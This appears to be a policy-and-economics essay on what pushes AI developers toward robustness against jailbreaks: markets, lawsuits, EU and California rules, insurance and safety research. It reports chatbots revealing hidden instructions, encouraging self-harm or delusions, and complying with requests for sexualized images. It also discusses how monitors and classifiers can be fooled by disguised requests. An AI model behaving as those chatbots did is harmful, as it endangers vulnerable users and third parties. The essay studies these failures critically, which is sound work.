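The tracker may make such comparisons easier. Open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and Kolter said a business that hosts an open model itself needs to know how the model behaves by default. He hopes that public scores will start a "race to the top". If so, open models with better scores should draw users from those with worse ones, even when both are free.

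### How long embarrassment lasts

Customers who never read benchmarks may still hear about a scandal. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Within days, users had got it to reveal its hidden instructions and its code name, Sydney. In a long conversation with *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

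Microsoft reacted the next day by limiting conversations to five questions each, because the strangest answers came in long ones. The limit was quick and easy to impose, but it also cut off long conversations about ordinary things. Microsoft began to relax it within a week. In early March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. The publicity may even have helped, since many people wanted to see the strange chatbot for themselves.

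A worse scandal followed in July 2025, when xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. xAI blamed an update that had made Grok too easily influenced by users' posts, including extremist ones, which is a failure of robustness. Less than a week later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same amount it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each. The department had probably decided on the contract before the scandal, but it still went ahead.

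A year later, Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested. We can't know how robust it would have been without the scandal. But if embarrassment were as strong an incentive as the market argument suggests, xAI would have had more reason than any other developer to catch up.

Investors may be less forgiving than users. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a software company's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when somebody announced a security flaw in its product. The fall was larger when the flaw was severe or the company had no fix ready. For an AI developer worth $500 billion, 0.6% would be $3 billion, ten times the $300 million yearly cost of the safeguard in the earlier example. However, investors already know that people jailbreak every model, so another jailbreak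 may not surprise them enough to move the price.

Investors do react when a developer seems to be falling behind. In the same month as the Sydney affair, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a telescope. Investors seem to have worried mainly that Google was losing to Microsoft. A loss like that gives a company a strong reason to release a more impressive model soon, but little reason to make the model harder to hijack.

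## Whether the law makes developers pay for failures

Customers can punish a developer only for failures they notice and care about. A court can make the developer compensate people who were never its customers, such as the hospital patients in the earlier example, which raises the developer's private share of the harm.

### Where liability runs out

One limit is that the harm may exceed the developer's assets, as in Dean Ball's cyberattack example. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that the size of this problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

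Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and thorough testing would halve that chance at a cost of $200 million a year. Testing would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million a year. The developer has assets of only $30 billion.

| Legal rule | What testing saves the developer | What testing costs | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.5% × $30bn = $150m | $200m | Doesn't test |
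| Negligence | 1% × $30bn = $300m | $200m | Tests |

Under negligence, a developer that tests properly owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so testing removes all of its legal risk instead of half. But the rule works only if courts know how much testing to expect. Also, a developer with less than $20 billion wouldn't test under either rule.

Liability also fails when victims can't prove what caused the harm. In principle, courts could make up for this with larger awards. If only one victim in five can prove a case, damages of five times the harm would make the developer expect to pay as much as if every victim could. But larger awards exhaust the developer's assets sooner.

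Developers are also harder to hold liable when a user commits a crime with their model. Courts often hold that a careless company is not liable for someone else's deliberate crime unless it should have foreseen the crime. AI developers test their models for this kind of misuse and publish the results, so they can't easily call it unforeseeable. But the victim may still have to show that the criminal would have failed without the model, which is difficult if a rival's model or an ordinary web search would have given the same help.

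### How much should a developer owe?

It might seem obvious that a developer should owe the full harm. Choi and colleagues reach a different answer for a single firm that is deciding whether and when to release a possibly unsafe product. The firm ignores any harm beyond its liability, but it also ignores the benefit to consumers beyond its own profit. These two errors cancel out when

(D − L)/L = C/B,

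where D is the total harm, L the firm's liability, C the consumers' benefit and B the firm's profit.

Suppose an unsafe model would do $20 billion of harm, while a safe one would bring the firm $1 billion in profit and consumers $3 billion in benefits. The firm would receive a quarter of the safe model's combined $4 billion in gains, so the right liability is a quarter of the unsafe model's harm, or $5 billion.

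To check this, suppose the firm must release the model now or never. Society gains $4 billion from release if the model is safe and loses $20 billion if it isn't, so release is worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 4/24, or about 17%.

| Firm's liability | Firm releases if the chance of an unsafe model is below | Compared with what is best for society |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 50% | Too reckless |
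| $5bn | 17% | The same |
| $20bn | 5% | Too cautious |

The same $5 billion in liability is far too little to make the firm invest enough in robustness, though. Suppose the firm will release the model anyway, and a safeguard would lower the chance that the model is unsafe by one percentage point. Society gains 1% of the $24 billion difference between a safe model and an unsafe one, or $240 million. The firm gains 1% of $6 billion, or $60 million. It would have to owe $23 billion to value the safeguard as highly as society does. Choi and colleagues don't study safeguards, but their assumptions imply that no single level of liability would lead the firm to make the right decisions about both release and safeguards.

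The effect of liability also depends on what the developer believes, because a developer that is sure its model is safe expects to pay nothing, however large the damages would be. When firms compete, each can still gain by releasing first. Choi and colleagues therefore think that direct regulation, based on an assessment of the risks, may be justified alongside liability.

### A safeguard that wears off

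The best-known lawsuit about a chatbot's safeguards is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

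OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and, according to Storyboard18, argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

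If getting around a safeguard always counted as misuse that excuses the developer, developers would have no legal reason to make their safeguards hard to get around. But if developers were liable for every bypass, even excellent safeguards would be no defense, because nobody has built one that always works. A court could consider how hard the bypass was, since a safeguard that a distressed teenager can defeat alone is much weaker than one that takes a government expert seven hours to defeat.

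The other dispute concerns long conversations. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but violate its safeguards many messages later. This failure doesn't require an attacker, and people in serious trouble may be especially likely to have long conversations.

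The statement helps the family show that the weakness is real. But OpenAI published it after Adam's death, so the family still needs evidence of what the company knew earlier. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that they have since added a more serious allegation, that OpenAI changed its rules in the months before he died so that ChatGPT would try to comfort and engage users who talked about self-harm instead of refusing. If this is true, the failure came partly from OpenAI's choice of rules and not only from a technical weakness.

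OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the lawsuit. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that emerges gradually. The timing fits the idea that lawsuits encourage robustness, but OpenAI was also under public pressure and facing a federal inquiry into chatbots' effects on children.

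No court has yet decided who is right. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reported that a California court combined the Raine case with 11 others in a single proceeding in early 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to be added to that proceeding.

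### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability generally applies to products but not services, so whether it covers chatbots depends largely on whether they count as products. The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service".

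The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The parties settled before the court decided those claims.

Lawyers describe the ruling differently. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. Both are partly right. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. This was also an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have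 to follow it.

The distinction between design and ideas could help victims of weak safeguards, because a safeguard that weakens during long conversations looks like a design flaw, whereas a single harmful sentence looks like an idea. If other courts agree, developers could owe damages for such flaws even if no one proves they were careless. The judgment-proof problem wouldn't matter much in these cases, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to compensate a family.

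Some plaintiffs also argue in court that competition led developers to neglect safety. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs, but that a later model, GPT-4o, gave him advice. They accuse OpenAI of skipping safety tests on GPT-4o to keep up with Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). They also cite a California law that stops AI companies from defending themselves by claiming that the AI acted autonomously, but they still have to prove that ChatGPT's advice caused their son's death.

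Another family argues that OpenAI protects people who can make it pay. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she would come off her medication. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules, users can't override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority.

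Copyright owners had already won large sums from AI companies by then, so the contrast fits the view that developers guard most carefully against harms they have to pay for. But it could also reflect concern for users, few of whom lose much when a chatbot won't reproduce a novel. An absolute ban on advice about prescriptions would leave many harmless questions unanswered, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

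### When the user harms someone else

Unlike Adam Raine and Bowen Wan, Suzanne Adams was not a user. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI in the combined California proceeding, and his estate is suing separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let both cases continue. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others is a somewhat different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. He didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

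The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack and either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognize the threat. This is a simpler version of the hospital example, with an alleged criminal between the developer and the victim.

A third case shows how hard it can be to prove a claim. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, but Gates must prove both what his wife did and what ChatGPT contributed, and she may be innocent.

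State governments can avoid some of these difficulties. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida's had in June, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also complain that its guardrails are easy to circumvent. States can often win penalties for deceptive claims without proving that a product caused a particular death. However, a developer can reduce the risk of these penalties either by making its models more robust or by promising less.

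### The Grok images

The clearest case of harm to outsiders began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking xAI's Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

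Many of these users didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok complied with their plain requests. The problem was at first a missing safeguard, and it became a test of robustness once xAI added one.

Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission opened an investigation under its law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6%.

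On January 9, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but it also let xAI keep earning money from them. Five days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal. In early February, Reuters reported that its journalists could still get sexualized pictures from Grok, even after telling it that the people shown hadn't consented.

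Regulators can therefore make a developer act quickly to protect people who aren't its customers, but making that protection robust is harder. xAI's first changes also resemble what we would expect from a company responding to headlines, since they addressed the requests that reporters had described and left other routes open.

These victims also had the unusual advantage that Grok posted many of the images under its own name, on a network belonging to the same company, so nobody had to work out which model had made them. The student's classmate in the earlier example would have no such evidence. Ofcom and the European Commission also relied on laws about online platforms, which may not apply to a company that only supplies an image model for other people's apps.

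### Rules that apply before a lawsuit

Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. The new rules differ in what they require of developers.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for harm caused by defective products they put on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software, ending the argument over whether software is a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, a court can presume either or both. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. A company can't reduce what it owes on the grounds that someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

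These provisions address two of the gaps in liability, victims' lack of proof and the presence of a criminal between developer and victim. They don't address the third, which is that a bankrupt company can't pay damages. The directive also leaves out many victims of weak safeguards. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to personal property or data, but not for purely financial losses. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam can't recover them under the directive, and a bank can't recover its losses when a stranger hijacks its AI agent. Courts will also have to decide how easy a model must be to jailbreak before it counts as defective.

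The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, document it and reduce the serious risks they find. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaking. Neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical standard, such as a minimum cost for a successful attack.

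Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented firm with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, which equals one year's cost of the safeguard it declined. A single fine would therefore be a weak deterrent if the firm expected to go several years without paying for the safeguard. The Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, which could cost the firm much more.

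California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own plans. The fines make it more expensive for a developer to break its plan, but the developer still decides how much to promise in it.

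The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty.

| Rule | Does it charge for harm? | Does it require a level of robustness? | Does it require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, for certain harms to individuals | Only indirectly, because defective products lead to damages | When a court orders it |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | No, it fines breaches of duty | Testing and risk reduction, with no numerical minimum | Mainly to regulators |
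| California SB 53 | No | No | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | No binding duty |

Unlike FAR.AI's minimum standard, none of these rules lists attacks that a model has to withstand. The AI Act comes closest, and its effect on robustness will depend on how strictly the Commission interprets it.

### Insurers pull back

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

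Insurers worry most that many customers could make claims at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict how many it will pay for in a year. But if 10,000 companies use the same model and someone finds a prompt injection that works on it, all of them could be hit in the same week.

Exclusions have mixed effects on robustness. A travel agency that can't insure its chatbot has more reason to choose a robust model and to pressure the provider. But if the agency goes bankrupt, the people harmed may get nothing. Insurance sold with little scrutiny would protect them but weaken the agency's incentive. Insurance that costs less for robust models could protect them and keep the incentive, and a few specialist insurers now test AI systems before covering them.

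Shavell also explained why the companies that most need insurance may not buy it. The developer with $30 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. Full cover would cost it $1 billion a year, even if the insurer added no markup. Without insurance, its expected loss is only $300 million a year, because bankruptcy protects it from the rest, so it is better off uninsured. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers, but insurers would have to be willing to sell it.

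### Should the law limit what developers owe?

Some people want to reduce developers' liability. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish details of how their models work and where they fail, and they could still be sued for recklessness. Supporters argue that professionals are trained to check the AI's output and are already responsible for their own mistakes.

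This reasoning fits ordinary errors better than attacks. A doctor may notice that a recommended dose is ten times too high, but she probably won't notice an instruction hidden in a patient's scanned records, and she can't fix the model that followed it. In Tsoy's analysis, it made little difference which firm the law made pay, because the provider and its customers adjusted the fee. But a doctor with a small practice can't negotiate with OpenAI the way a large downstream firm can.

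Dean Ball has proposed a broader bargain, in which developers who choose to follow the standards of a government-licensed private oversight body would be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse. He worries that courts would otherwise make AI policy one case at a time, with rules nobody could know in advance. This is a serious concern, since developers can't plan for a standard that a jury sets after the accident.

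The objection to Ball's bargain is that it would remove liability where market pressure is already weakest, because the victims of misuse are often not the developer's customers. Developers might also look for the most lenient body, as Anderson's software companies looked for lenient evaluators. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax body's license. The bargain could improve robustness if the bodies measured how hard models are to break, but not if they only checked that the paperwork was complete.

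The law professor Gabriel Weil would move in the opposite direction. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a failure does $50 million of damage, and failures like it have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $5 trillion disaster. The court would add 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion, to the damages. A large developer could pay that, but not the full $5 trillion.

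This proposal is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem because it charges the developer while it still has money. But a court would need a basis for the 1 in 1,000 figure, and honest experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred. Some disasters would also happen without a smaller accident first. A developer that might owe $5 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, so the proposal would work best alongside strict rules on reporting incidents.

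## What is left to safety-motivated research

Even if nobody can make developers pay for a failure, people who care about the harm could do the robustness work that developers leave undone. Safety-motivated work is research or engineering that people do to reduce harm, not for expected profit. The researchers who want to do it, and the charities and governments that fund them, disagree about whether robustness is a good use of their time and money. Outsiders add little if companies will do the work anyway.

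### Why companies might leave it alone

Some safety researchers concluded that robustness was a good subject for them because the rest of the field would neglect it. For years, image researchers competed for the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training a classifier to resist attacks lowers that accuracy, so people chasing the record had no reason to do it. The safety researchers also accepted that if robustness ever became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, everyone else would take it up and they should move on.

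Other safety researchers replied that a more robust system can be a more valuable product even if it is slightly less accurate, so a company may pay for robustness that an academic focused on ImageNet scores would ignore. The argument from accuracy is also weaker for chatbots than for image classifiers, because a separate safety classifier can block dangerous requests without changing the chatbot's other answers.

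Another argument is that other kinds of safety research depend on robustness. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI pointed out that most plans for making advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check the main model. For example, developers often train a chatbot to earn higher scores from a reward model, which has learned from people's ratings how to score answers. If the reward model gives high scores to some kinds of bad answer, training will tend to make the chatbot produce them. Reward models do give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier way of writing.

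The pressure on the helper comes from the developer's own training process, not from criminals, so a company could stop every jailbreak and still have this problem. FAR.AI considered the risk highest when the helper's scores directly shape the main model. The risk is lower when the helper only checks the finished model, but a company whose model fails the check will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the model more chances to get past the helper.

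Making AI helpers more capable may not be enough to make them robust. Researchers at FAR.AI and their colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human.

FAR.AI expected companies to spend much more on robustness once a large part of the economy depended on AI, but it worried about the timing. In March 2023 it gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These numbers are guesses from before most of the progress on safeguards.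 But they illustrate how companies could make their systems robust eventually but too late, because they would already have used helper models that weren't robust to train their most powerful models.

Even so, FAR.AI didn't urge more safety researchers to work on robustness, which it thought had already received a lot of attention with only modest results. It preferred methods that still work when a helper fails. For instance, a developer could use several independent helpers of different kinds, or occasionally return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the current helper. The helper then only has to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way.

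### Counting the papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to find out which safety research companies were already doing. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Some came from the companies' websites, and others came from searching a large preprint archive for titles with safety terms, limited to papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They put each of the 80 papers into the category that fitted it best.

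Ten papers, or 13%, were about robustness. Another 31 were about better ways of using human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's internal workings.

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered whether reputation, regulation and usefulness gave companies reasons to work on each subject. They found that robustness could help with all three. A more robust chatbot would have spared Microsoft the Sydney affair. Regulators may demand strong proof that driverless cars and surgical robots are reliable. Customers can trust a robust system with higher-stakes work, which will often be worth some loss of peak performance. Companies may keep robustness research secret to avoid helping attackers, so Delaney and colleagues concluded that the subject "may be even less neglected" than it appears from the count.

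They saw more need for outside money in three other subjects: simple models that researchers deliberately give bad traits such as deceptiveness, the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and new kinds of AI that would be safer by design.

This is good evidence that companies have reasons to make their products reliable, but weaker evidence that they have reasons to prevent jailbreaks that hurt outsiders. The robustness category also covers unusual inputs, such as a strange stop sign, and the examples of commercial incentives are mostly failures that would upset customers or embarrass the company. A hospital that buys a surgical robot will insist that it works, but a pensioner who loses money to a scammer using a jailbroken model has no such influence over the model's developer.

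The point about secrecy is uncertain too, because outsiders can't tell a company with a large secret program from one with none. A paper can also represent a few weeks of one person's work or a year of a team's. Delaney and colleagues left open how promising each subject is, so a funder could accept their whole analysis and still support robustness.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives newer counts for the wider field. It counts 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, of which 298 (again 13%) were about adversarial robustness. Another 286 were about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 199 about safeguards, so the three subjects make up about a third of the total. A language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts, so the categories are rough.

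The same count suggests that safety research in general relies less on the safety community than it used to. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. However, a researcher with no such link may still care about preventing harm.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found an even sharper rise at ten conferences. Robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The 2020 share was only about six papers, too few for a reliable percentage, while the 2025 share was more than 700. With hundreds of new papers a year, the subject isn't neglected in the ordinary sense, but the papers may still miss what matters most. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and automated attacks have often been worse than skilled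 people at breaking models.

Published papers also reveal little about the safeguards companies run. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, and found only four about moderation and filtering. Companies filter requests every day, so they probably haven't published most of what they know about filtering. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, counted posts on company websites and found a falling share of safety research at Anthropic, but a reader pointed out that the count seemed to have missed a separate Anthropic blog full of safety work.

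### Can monitoring replace robustness?

Some safety researchers argue that a company might not need a highly robust model to prevent catastrophic misuse, because it can watch for dangerous users instead. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers to complete a dangerous project, and monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each request. If the chances are independent, the probability that monitoring misses all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The company can also avoid telling users when it has flagged them, so that they can't find out which ways of disguising requests work before it closes their accounts.

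Software would choose the most suspicious requests for people to review. If a customer pays $20 a month and makes 300 requests, and a reviewer earns $15 an hour and spends 15 seconds on each, reviewing every request would cost $18.75, nearly the whole subscription. Reviewing one request in 1,000 would cost about 2 cents.

Critics reply that this still requires robustness, because the software that picks out suspicious requests has to resist attacks too. The 5% chances are not independent if one disguise fools the software every time. If 30% of attackers have such a disguise, the company will catch at most 70%, however many requests they make. Even without such disguises, about one attacker in 170 would get through, which may be too many if the result could be a pandemic.

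The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Monitoring needs a classifier that is fairly hard to fool, but not impossible to fool, and a better classifier leaves people fewer requests to review. One researcher who argued for more work on robustness still thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produce.

Customers may also dislike having their data kept for monitoring, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. Monitoring for repeated misuse does little against a prompt injection that steals someone's money on the first attempt, and a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

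### What a company can keep for itself

Whether companies will do the work anyway depends on how much of the benefit they can keep. When a developer makes its own agents harder to hijack, it can sell them to more banks, so it keeps much of the benefit. Suppose it plans to spend $20 million on finding prompt injections, and a charity offers to do $5 million of the same work for free. The developer may cut its own budget to $15 million, in which case the charity would have saved the developer $5 million without making anyone safer.

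Cheaper defenses that anyone can copy are different. The firm in the earlier example declined a safeguard at $300 million a year but would have adopted it at $50 million. Suppose a $30 million research project might find the $50 million version, which would stay useful for three years. If the project succeeds, the firm gains $25 million a year after paying for the safeguard, and society gains $700 million a year. The table shows the expected gains over three years.

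| Chance that the project succeeds | Firm's expected gain | Society's expected gain | What happens without outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $37.5m | $1.05bn | The firm pays for the project |
| 10% | $7.5m | $210m | Nobody pays, though the project is worthwhile |
| 1% | $0.75m | $21m | Nobody pays, and nobody should |

Outside money does the most good in the middle row, where the project is too risky for the firm but worth the risk for the public. In the top row, it only replaces what the firm would have spent. A funder can't easily tell these cases apart, because a firm hoping for free research has a reason to say it wouldn't pay for the project itself.

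A company can also have a selfish reason to publish a defense. In the earlier example of two rivals, adopting a safeguard left a firm better off only if its rival adopted it too. Publishing a cheaper and more precise version makes the rival more likely to adopt it. But publication can also help attackers, and the company loses any advantage it had from being the only one with a good defense.

Independent testing is harder for companies to provide, because the testers they hire depend on them. Delaney and colleagues shared Anderson's worry that companies would choose lenient evaluators, and thought governments and philanthropists might need to support safety evaluations however much companies spent on them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which grades AI companies on safety, noted that more companies were having their models evaluated but called the external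 reviews "far from independent". The following July, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers.

Good outside testing requires data as well as money. Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies have records of how people use their models and how safeguards fail. They propose giving vetted researchers and auditors access to some of this data, with legal protection for companies that share it. Without such access, a well-funded tester can still measure how hard a model is to jailbreak, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard, but can't find out how often real users succeed.

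Companies may have the least reason to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can't update every copy, and users can remove any classifier that comes with the model. Training the model to resist jailbreaks doesn't help much either, because users can retrain it to comply.

One alternative is unlearning, which reduces what a model knows about a dangerous subject. In an experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, it lowered a model's score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions almost to the level of guessing, with little loss on ordinary tests. Only two of their 80 papers were about this kind of unlearning. They expected companies to do more, partly because privacy law gives them another reason to learn to delete information. But a user with the right data may be able to restore the knowledge by retraining the model. A developer that gives its model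 away earns little from making this harder, so outside research on protections that survive retraining is unlikely to replace much company spending.

### Profit or conscience?

Safety teams inside companies built some of the leading defenses, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A company that cared only about profit could have paid for these defenses, since they helped it release a valuable model. Employees who wanted to prevent a biological attack could also have pushed for them, even if they lost the company money. The same people would be named on the paper in either case, so we can't infer the motive from who wrote it.

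Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis, although reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of all three companies. They found it unclear how those values would affect the choice of research, and thought companies might care more about profit as the stakes grew. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which shows that founding values don't guarantee robustness.

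Companies' motives for robustness work help predict whether they will keep doing it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Robustness work that is profitable may continue regardless of what companies promise, but work that depends on a few committed employees and executives could shrink when they leave or lose a budget dispute.

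Someone deciding whether to join a company's safeguards team can ask whether the company would have filled the job anyway. If so, she adds only the difference between her work and that of the person it would otherwise have hired. That difference may be small if she works on attacks that worry the company's customers. It could be much larger if she persuades the company to publish a defense its rivals can use, or to protect people who will never be its customers.
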